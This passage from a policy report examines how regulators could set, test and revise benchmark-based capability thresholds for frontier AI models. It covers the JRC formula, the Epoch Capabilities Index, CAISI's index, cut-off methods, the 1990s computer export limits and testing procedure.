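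The wording of the second step also needs fixing. The proposal drops a model that scores lower than "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that the model must miss both minimums or only one. The study's opening summary suggests that missing one is enough, since it refers to poor performance on individual benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, with 44.4% and 37.7%, misses only the second minimum, so it would be dropped only under that reading.

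### Llama 3.1 405B: over one line and under the other

Compute and benchmark thresholds can give very different results for the same model, as they do for Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute of about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is well above the EU's threshold. Under the proposal, it passes the first step with 73.2%. In the second step, it misses the GPQA-diamond minimum with 35.9% but clears the MATH-level-5 minimum by 0.2 points. If a model drops out only when it misses both minimums, Llama goes on to the third step, where it scores 0.523, well below GPT-4o's 0.993.

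More than half of that gap comes from GPQA-diamond. To close the gap, Llama would need about 4.6 more points on every benchmark, or about 14 more on GPQA-diamond alone. Better prompts might add a few points but are unlikely to add 14.

A model could also score high on benchmarks but fall below the compute threshold. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.108, above GPT-4o, with fewer than a fifth of Llama's parameters. By the estimate $C \approx 6PD$, a model of that size crosses the EU's threshold only if its developer trains it on more than about 23 trillion tokens, about 1.5 times as many as Llama received.

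A result like Llama's would be useful evidence for a provider contesting the compute presumption. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the ranking would hold with different models, benchmarks or testing conditions.

### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered their data in several ways and used Kendall's tau to compare the new rankings with the original. Tau is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.966 means that nine pairs reversed.

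| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.913 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 random models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.978 |
| 30 random models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.813 |

For errors of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.721 and 0.818, with no explanation. Even the lower one would mean that most pairs kept their order. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where weights calculated from only three models still produce a similar ranking. The likely reason is that strong models tend to do well on all four tests, so almost any sensible weights give much the same order, which is another argument for the plain average.

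However, Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, while a regulator cares mostly about models near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.942, just 0.051 below GPT-4o. If the weights and the cut-off stay fixed, random errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would lift Mistral Large over the cut-off about 35% of the time, but would almost never lift Llama over it. Considering only random error, the result for Llama is therefore more reliable than the result for Mistral Large.

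The method has weaknesses that these tests do not remove. The first component explains only 69% of the variance in the standardised results, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. If all four benchmarks were equally correlated, 69% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59 between any two of them. That is substantial, but models could still have quite different strengths. The first three components together explain 93% of the variance, compared with 97% in the earlier research the method builds on.

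Some of the data are also poor. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with values estimated from the pattern in the rest of the table. This tends to make the benchmarks look more consistent than they are, and the table does not mark the estimates. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. One of those numbers is almost certainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Such rows are far from the cut-off, but they still affect the means and the weights.

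According to the study, the meaning of the first component is not fully established, and the component could change as new models and benchmarks are added to the table. The study also leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying systemic-risk models under the AI Act.

Since 2025, the formula has become less able to separate the best models. Its maximum score, for full marks on all four tests, is 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.107 in the original table, and a model with 97% on every test would score 4.60. To fix this, the regulator would have to replace the benchmarks, which would make scores less comparable, as under Microsoft's 70% rule.

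### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this problem by placing old and new benchmarks on one scale that has no maximum. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its code is public. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and members of its safety team worked on the paper. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently, but a regulator that adopted the method should disclose Google DeepMind's role, since the threshold would apply to Google's models.

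The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model $m$ an ability $C_m$, which is its ECI. Every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected result is

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability much better, but over a narrower range. A model at 129 should score only about 3% on ARC-AGI and one at 162 about 97%, so the test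 is nearly useless for comparing models below 129 or above 162.

Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two. In an invented example, the old test has a difficulty of 120 and both tests have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability is 120. Model B scores 88% on the old test, which implies an ability of about 140. B scores 27% on the new test, which implies that the new test has a difficulty of about 150. Model C has taken only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is about 160. C's ability is therefore about 40 points higher than A's, even though they have no test in common.

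Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The values below come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

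| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

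The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The page on Claude Opus 4.5, which seems to be more recent than the September data, lists a best score of 173.

These figures undermine the verdict on Llama. The Joint Research Centre formula puts it below Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro, and clearly below GPT-4o. On the ECI, it is level with the three versions of GPT-4o, which range from 128.8 to 129.4, and slightly ahead of the other three models. The intervals are too wide to establish that Llama and GPT-4o are equally capable, but they don't support treating the two differently. Llama's low score in the formula was robust to random errors, but it may depend on which four benchmarks the study used and how it ran them. If a provider relies on the formula to contest the presumption, the Commission will probably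 bring up the ECI.

The index would be difficult to use as a legal threshold because its values change. Epoch AI recalculates them all together as new results arrive, and warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data and 152 on its own page, so it would have crossed a cut-off of 150 without its developer doing anything. A regulator could avoid this by freezing one edition of the index for a set period.

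### Who uses a capability index

The EU, Chinese and American state rules do not name the ECI, and the federal cyber benchmark is classified. Anthropic, however, uses a version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's commentary, explains that the company applies Epoch AI's method but adds results from its internal benchmarks. This version, the "AECI", first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One day after publishing the card, Anthropic (2026) changed the wording to distinguish the AECI from the public index. The two indices can give the same model different values, so a rule would have to specify which one applies. Anthropic published its values only as a plot, and outsiders cannot recalculate them without the internal results.

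Anthropic uses the index to track the pace of progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the AECI trajectory among its tests of autonomy, along with a comparison with human researchers, internal measures of research speed and outside testing. Anthropic concluded that the model's effect on the company's research was in line with current trends. The index is one piece of evidence for a judgement here, as Google DeepMind's quizzes were in biology.

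The US government has built its own index, which CAISI (2026) used to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American ones. The method is related to Epoch AI's, but it assigns a difficulty to each task rather than to each benchmark as a whole. It also gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance.

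CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which included questions developers could not have seen, it looked similar to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before it knew the results. A regulator should also choose its benchmarks in advance, because a company that could choose them after seeing the results could pick the ones that made its model look weak.

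### What one number hides

A capability index suits a legal term such as "high-impact capabilities", which concerns a model's general level. It is much less suitable for a rule about a particular danger. CAISI's results for four models show why:

| Model | CAISI's overall score | Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 100% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 92% | 46% |
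| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 97% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 90% | 32% |

All four models score within ten points of one another on the mathematics test, but their cyber scores range from 32% to 71%. DeepSeek V4 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test but 14 points lower on the cyber test. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain.

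An average can hide a model that is strong in one dangerous domain and weak in the others, which would worry a regulator. Suppose a rule uses a simple average over five domains with a cut-off of 55%. A model that scores 90% in cyber and 40% in the other four averages 50% and stays below the line, while a harmless model that scores 56% in every domain crosses it. The Joint Research Centre formula would do worse because it contains no cyber test, so an improvement in hacking alone could not change the score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in their own field.

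Claude Mythos Preview came close to being a real example of a general score hiding a large advance in one area. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known software flaw into an attack. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates of the model's score on the general index put it on the existing trend, so someone who watched only that score would have seen ordinary progress. Epoch AI had not published an official general score at the time, which is a further problem for a rule that depends on one.

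Domain-specific scores can show strengths that a general score hides. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's ability using only its results in that domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tests. To get a domain score, a model needs informative results on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

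The cyber version took more work because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 and estimated their difficulties in a separate calculation. The cyber version also covers models with few other results, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has a cyber score but no general one.

Epoch AI scales domain scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether cyber ability as a whole is growing faster than mathematical ability. They can still show that one model is unusually strong in cyber for its general level, or that a family of models has suddenly improved. A regulator that wants its cut-off to represent a fixed level of hacking skill would have to tie it to particular tasks instead.

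Biology is harder to cover with a combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that adding coding benchmarks to an assessment of biological capabilities would not help, and the same is true of most benchmarks in a general index. Anthropic keeps its chemical and biological tests separate from the AECI. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. A general score would not have shown that the model could help with the first task but not replace experts in the second.

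A regulator can use both general and domain scores by setting a cut-off for each and applying a trigger to any model that crosses at least one. CAISI already reports overall and cyber capabilities separately in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. More cut-offs mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing each of four independent cut-offs, it has an 18.5% chance of crossing at least one. The regulator could raise each cut-off slightly to compensate, but it would then miss more of the specialised models the domain scores were meant to find.

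## Setting the cut-off and revising it

Once a regulator has a score, it must choose the value at which duties begin. Different methods of choosing can produce quite different values on the same test. In the invented example below, a regulator tests cyber skills, and the best model scores 82%.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Score of a model that the regulator considers borderline | 60% |
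| Distance from the frontier | Best score of a year ago | 68% |
| Expert baseline | Average score of ten security professionals | 70% |
| Harm scenario | Level at which a novice has a 10% chance of completing an attack | 63% |
| Early warning | Twelve points below the harm-scenario level | 51% |

A model that scores 65% would cross three of these cut-offs and stay below the other two.

### Comparing with other models

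Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose a reference model that it considers "on the border of being included". For the simpler version of their method, they suggest OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Many people have used a model by the time it becomes the reference, so the regulator has some idea of what a model at that level does in practice.

A reference model also protects against changes in the testing method. Suppose better tools add five points to every model's score. A model that used to score 58% now scores 63% and crosses a fixed cut-off of 60%, although the model hasn't changed. If the cut-off is instead the score of a reference model that used to get 60%, rerunning the reference model raises the cut-off to 65%, and the tested model stays below it. This works only while the reference model is available, and companies retire old models. A regulator could keep a copy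 or choose a model that anyone can download.

The regulator still has to explain why the reference model is borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest placing the cut-off between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that doesn't, so someone must first decide which models qualify. The gap can be very narrow, as it was between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

A regulator can instead set duties by how far a model is behind the best, with stricter duties at a smaller distance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art, and recommends a basic level of outside audit for all of them. Companies closest to the state of the art would aim for a second level, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's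 own statements.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, a cut-off one year behind Claude Fable 5's 162.5 would be about 148.5. GPT-5, at 150, would be just above it. This method suits the EU AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, but it makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. The rule must also specify whether unreleased models count, because if they do, one laboratory's unreleased model could raise the cut-off and free its competitors from their duties.

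### Comparing with people

An expert baseline is easier to explain to a legislature, and it doesn't change when models improve. But choosing and testing the experts is difficult. If the ten professionals in the example average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of all such professionals runs from about 61% to 79%. A larger panel would narrow the range but cost more. A model that scores the same as an expert may also be more dangerous, since someone can run a thousand copies of it at once.

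A regulator could also express the cut-off in human working time. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents succeed at in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At the time of the report, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if a regulator set a cut-off of eight hours when the best agents managed one hour, agents would reach it after three doublings, or about 21 months.

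### Working back from a harm

The harm-scenario method starts with an outcome the regulator wants to prevent. Suppose an attack has five stages, a novice relies on the model at each one, and the test score is a fair estimate of the chance of success at each stage. If the stages are independent, a novice has a 10% chance of completing the attack when the score is $0.1^{1/5}$, or about 63%. If the novice can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 10% at a score of about 40%.

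Only this method connects the cut-off directly to harm, so it is the best choice for a rule about a particular danger. But as the example shows, one doubtful assumption can move the cut-off by 23 points. A regulator that uses this method should publish its assumptions so that experts can challenge them, unless publishing them would help an attacker.

A regulator can set an early-warning margin below any of these levels. The table uses a margin of twelve points, with eight for improvement before the next test and four for measurement error. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning for its alert thresholds.

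The EU's Code of Practice also provides for early warnings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety rules, signatories must justify the points at which they run lighter tests during a model's life, which can depend on factors such as time, training compute or user access. They must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far by any of them. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which would help a regulator decide how large a margin to leave.

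### Weighing the two errors

How cautious the cut-off should be depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a needless review (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed danger (a false negative). If the regulator reviews the model, the expected waste is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If it doesn't, the expected loss is $p\,C_{FN}$. A review is therefore worthwhile when

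$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as reviewing a safe one, the regulator should review any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being dangerous.

To turn this probability into a score, the regulator needs to know how danger rises with the score. Suppose that half of models scoring 80 are dangerous, and that the probability at a score of $s$ is

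$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2(s - 80)}}$$

The rule then gives these cut-offs:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when $p$ exceeds | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 76.5 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 65.0 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 53.5 |

Each tenfold change in relative cost moves the cut-off by 11.5 points, so officials don't need a precise estimate of the cost of a disaster. How steeply danger rises with the score matters at least as much. Halving the steepness from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the middle cut-off from 65 to 50.

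The right cut-off also depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. Suppose the consequence is a ban instead of a review, and banning a harmless model is ten times as bad as reviewing it. A miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off rises from 65 to 76.5. A law that attaches both consequences to the same score will probably lead to too few reviews or too many bans.

The formula assumes that a review always finds the danger and prevents the harm. If reviews succeed only half the time, the benefit is halved and the 5% rises to about 9%. The formula therefore implies that a regulator with poor tests should review fewer models, although improving the tests would be better.

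A more basic problem is that nobody knows $p$ very well. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 21 models at a given score are dangerous, a regulator would need to review 62 of them and find none dangerous. Few regulators will have that many similar models, so estimates of $p$ will rest largely on expert judgement. The formula is still useful because experts have to state both the probability and the costs to apply it.

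### The dual trigger

All these methods set a cut-off for capability. In his study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still help someone carry out a cyber-attack. He therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, in which safety benchmarks supplement the capability trigger.

Testing would have two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model takes cheap capability tests and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which may involve simulated conversations with users. A model that scores below the capability minimum and shows no warning signs generally needs no further testing. In the second tier, the remaining models take more demanding tests for particular risks, such as cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons. Models intended for high-risk uses, such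 as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, go to the second tier regardless of their general ability.

Vanschoren does not fully explain how the two results combine. His recommendation refers to "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, but he also writes that safety benchmarks can identify dangerous models that are not among the most capable. Suppose that 20 of 100 models cross a capability cut-off, 15 fail a safety benchmark, and five do both. The rule would classify five models as systemic-risk models if it required both results, and 30 if either were enough.

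The second reading fits the EU AI Act better. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, so a failed safety test cannot be an extra condition. The European Commission could still use a failed test as evidence when it considers designating a less capable model.

The tiers undermine this second use because most of the less capable models would finish testing before reaching the detailed safety tests. A model with mediocre general scores but strong hacking skills could finish at the first tier, where the quick tests cover only manipulation and loss of control. Adding a short cyber test and a short biology test to that tier would reduce this gap with little extra effort.

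Vanschoren considers safety benchmarks for cyber risks fairly mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, tests manipulation by having one AI try to persuade another to send it money. On AILuminate, a general safety benchmark covering 12 hazards, many models fail more than 10% of the time. If the cut-off were 10%, the regulator would need to examine how serious these models' failures were before imposing duties on all of them.

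### How quickly a cut-off ages

Even a carefully chosen cut-off can become outdated within months. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September, even though he had been more optimistic about progress than most forecasters.

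A regulator relying on that forecast might have set a trigger at 40%, expecting no model to cross it before 2027. The best model would have been 54 points above the trigger with three months of 2026 left, and a review scheduled for the end of the year would have come too late.

A regulator can guard against this by tying reviews to events as well as dates. For example, it could reconsider the cut-off as soon as a third developer crosses it. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A regulator could attach such conditions to a cut-off too, but it should keep the old number in force until a new one is ready.

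Raising the cut-off stops working once a benchmark approaches saturation. On a test of 200 questions, a model that answers 97% correctly has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a cut-off between 95% and 99% would sort the best models largely by luck. The regulator needs a harder test and has to find the score on it that corresponds to the old cut-off.

The regulator can link the old test to the new one by giving both to the same models, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models that score about 80% on the old test score about 35% on the new one, a cut-off of 80% becomes 35%. The regulator should do this while plenty of models still score around 80%. If it waits until every current model scores above 95%, it will have to retest old models, some of which may no longer be available.

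Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months, possibly with the help of an expert group. Vanschoren would extend this timetable to safety benchmarks. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter suggest reviewing the chapter itself less often, for example every two years, so that providers know what to expect. They would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases.

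The interval between updates matters a lot for a threshold defined by distance from the frontier. A threshold that starts one year behind the best models will be 18 months behind just before a six-monthly update, but three years behind just before a two-yearly one. But if updates are frequent, a company could plan a model under one cut-off, train it under a second and release it under a third. Publishing each new cut-off some months before it takes effect would help.

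### Fixed and moving cut-offs

An update can keep the cut-off at the same level of capability or raise that level as models improve. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, with scores spread evenly over the 20 points below the best. The best score rises by 14 points a year, old models stay in use, and the first cut-off is ten points below the best model.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
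| Models above a fixed cut-off | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Models above a cut-off that moves with the frontier | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The fixed cut-off soon covers every new model, as the projections for the compute thresholds also suggest. The moving cut-off keeps the regulator's workload steady, but in the second year it no longer covers any of the first year's ten models, which are no less capable of harm than before.

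Their release might still be reasonable if defences have improved, or if equally capable models are freely available and restricting one would achieve little. Only the first of these means that the danger has fallen. A staff shortage at the regulator would be a reason to lighten the duties on older models, but a poor reason to assume they are safe.

Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that models will lose their status as the threshold rises, and they find lowering it counter-intuitive because models keep improving. This position follows from the EU's relative definition. A cut-off based on a harm scenario, however, may need to come down, for instance if new tools let an attacker do with a model scoring 55% what used to take one scoring 63%.

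A regulator could use both kinds of cut-off. The fixed one would trigger basic duties, such as reporting incidents and blocking known dangerous requests, for as long as the danger lasts. The moving one would select a few models for expensive outside testing, on the grounds that people understand the newest models' abilities least.

### The number of developers a rule should cover

The chairs of the EU Code drafted its safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models, but that it might soon cover many that are not among the most advanced.

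They proposed four remedies:

- raise or otherwise update the compute threshold
- create a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption
- explore thresholds based on something other than compute, including capability
- announce that enforcement will concentrate on risks specific to the frontier

A target of this kind keeps the rules manageable, since regulators can supervise 15 companies much more closely than 150. But the chairs were counting providers, while most projections are for the number of models. If 15 providers each released ten models a year, the rules would cover 150 new models annually without exceeding the target. The target also wouldn't justify exempting a sixteenth company that builds a dangerous model.

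### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51(3) directs it to do so "when necessary". The Commission says it could also add thresholds. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to six. A benchmark cut-off that needed a new delegated act every six months could therefore be due for replacement before it took effect. The Commission would do better to put the method in the act and publish the current numbers separately, if the law allows that.

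The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold in its proposals to simplify digital law (Euronews, 2025).

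In an internal document from early 2026, the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). However, a summary of that report, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. By April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

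The delay is partly understandable, because a company that has spent months preparing to meet its duties would have reason to resent a change that exempted its competitors from them. But more models join the group every month without a decision, and the chairs' other remedies, such as clear enforcement priorities, would not require a delegated act.

California has a regular timetable but gives its agency less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can amend the compute threshold. An annual review makes it harder for officials to forget the threshold, but it could still stay unchanged for years if legislators are busy or divided.

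### A precedent: limits on computer exports

The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996, it rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS for most exports, according to Johnson's Senate testimony (2000). By August 2000, the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

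| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Just before the 2002 increase | 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |

Until 2000, military buyers in some countries faced a lower limit than civilian ones, so the series is not perfectly uniform. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years, equivalent to doubling it about every ten months. From August 2000 to the announcement of the last increase in January 2002, the limit doubled about every six months.

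Before each increase, the law required the president to determine whether buyers could get computers between the old and new limits from other countries, what military uses those computers would have, and how those uses would affect national security. These would be good questions for an AI regulator too. Before raising a cut-off from 60% to 70%, it could examine whether models scoring in that range were already freely available, what an attacker could do with them, and how much harm would follow.

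The executive branch answered the questions poorly. For the 2002 increase, it relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. An industry group had requested the increase, and officials did not formally study foreign supply. When the GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report, only one was making such a server. The report also contained little analysis of military uses. The Commerce Department maintained that its review had been thorough.

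The State Department conceded several faults but argued that controls no longer worked anyway, because a buyer could link many smaller computers. The Defense Department had concluded a few months earlier that such clusters were less capable than a single fast machine. An AI regulator would face a similar dispute over whether many copies of a weak model can do the work of a strong one.

The United States usually coordinated its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on export controls, but it made this increase alone. State Department officials warned that this might make future agreements harder to reach. Governments that share an AI threshold would need to agree on both the initial number and how to revise it.

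Raising the limit did not correct the flaws in MTOPS, the unit used to set it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an earlier report on the same limits, had explained that MTOPS did not measure how well a computer performed a particular task. The government replaced the unit in 2006, for reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips could by then do quickly, which overstated some machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector supercomputers, which were specialised machines of much greater military value.

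The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. A vector machine that performs two trillion operations a second therefore rates 1.8 weighted teraflops, which exceeds the limit of 0.75, while an ordinary cluster of the same speed rates 0.6 and falls below it. Officials based the weights partly on a standard speed benchmark. They also considered the clusters China could already build, so the limit reflected both the government's fears and what it could realistically control.

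While making these changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that a related rule on licence applications still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS. Officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit. AI thresholds are also copied into other documents. Microsoft, for example, sets one of its testing triggers at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and that figure would not change automatically if the Commission raised the EU's threshold.

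## Running the test and reporting the result

To test a model against a rule's cut-off, the tester fixes the settings, runs the test, repeats it, calculates the uncertainty and reports the result. The tester fixes the settings first because anyone who can change them after seeing a score can push it to the more convenient side of the cut-off. NAAIMES, the international measurement network, recommends that testers write down and approve their experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

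### Fixing the settings

The step-by-step procedure that Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre is a good base. For the four question-and-answer tests, it sets the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) to 1 and calls for one run of MMLU-Pro and three of each of the others. On agent tests, the model also gets tools for running shell commands and Python code and for editing files. The tools needn't be the best available, because the aim is to compare models, but they shouldn't be much worse than those in common use.

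The regulator could also publish the whole test as code in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Every tester would then use the same prompts and scoring. Several other settings would still need fixing, most of which NAAIMES covers in its guidance:

| Setting | What the tester fixes | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, not a product name | The developer may update the model behind the name |
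| Provider | The company that runs the model, and its settings | Some providers compress a model or limit how much text it can read |
| Safeguards | On or off | Refusals count as wrong answers |
| Reasoning effort | The level, where the tester can adjust it | More effort usually raises the score |
| Token budget | The limit for each attempt | Unfinished answers count as wrong |
| Attempts | How many, and how they combine into one result | One success in ten is easier than a high average |
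| Scoring code | The exact version, and any model that marks answers | A lenient marker raises every score |

The Centre's table gives a date for o3-mini but lists the reference model only as "gpt-4o", a name that covers several versions. A regulator that used this score as a legal cut-off would have to specify the version.

If the rule lets testers choose the prompt, they should choose it using different questions from those used for the final score. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will beat the average by about 3.7 points through luck alone. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

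On a test as small as GPQA-diamond, that split would leave about 50 of the 198 questions for the final score and double the standard error from 3.5 to 7 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and here a tester would do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the final score.

### Checking the set-up before the full run

A small trial run can catch mistakes before the full run. The tester compares its scores with the developer's published ones, investigates any large difference, and reads some of the model's answers, especially the failures. If a language model marks the answers, people should mark a sample too. A marker that accepts 5% of wrong answers turns a true score of 60% into 62%, and adding questions does not correct this error.

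During the full run, the tester logs everything the model received and produced, and how the marker judged each answer. Without these logs, nobody can later tell a wrong answer from a refusal or a software fault.

### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

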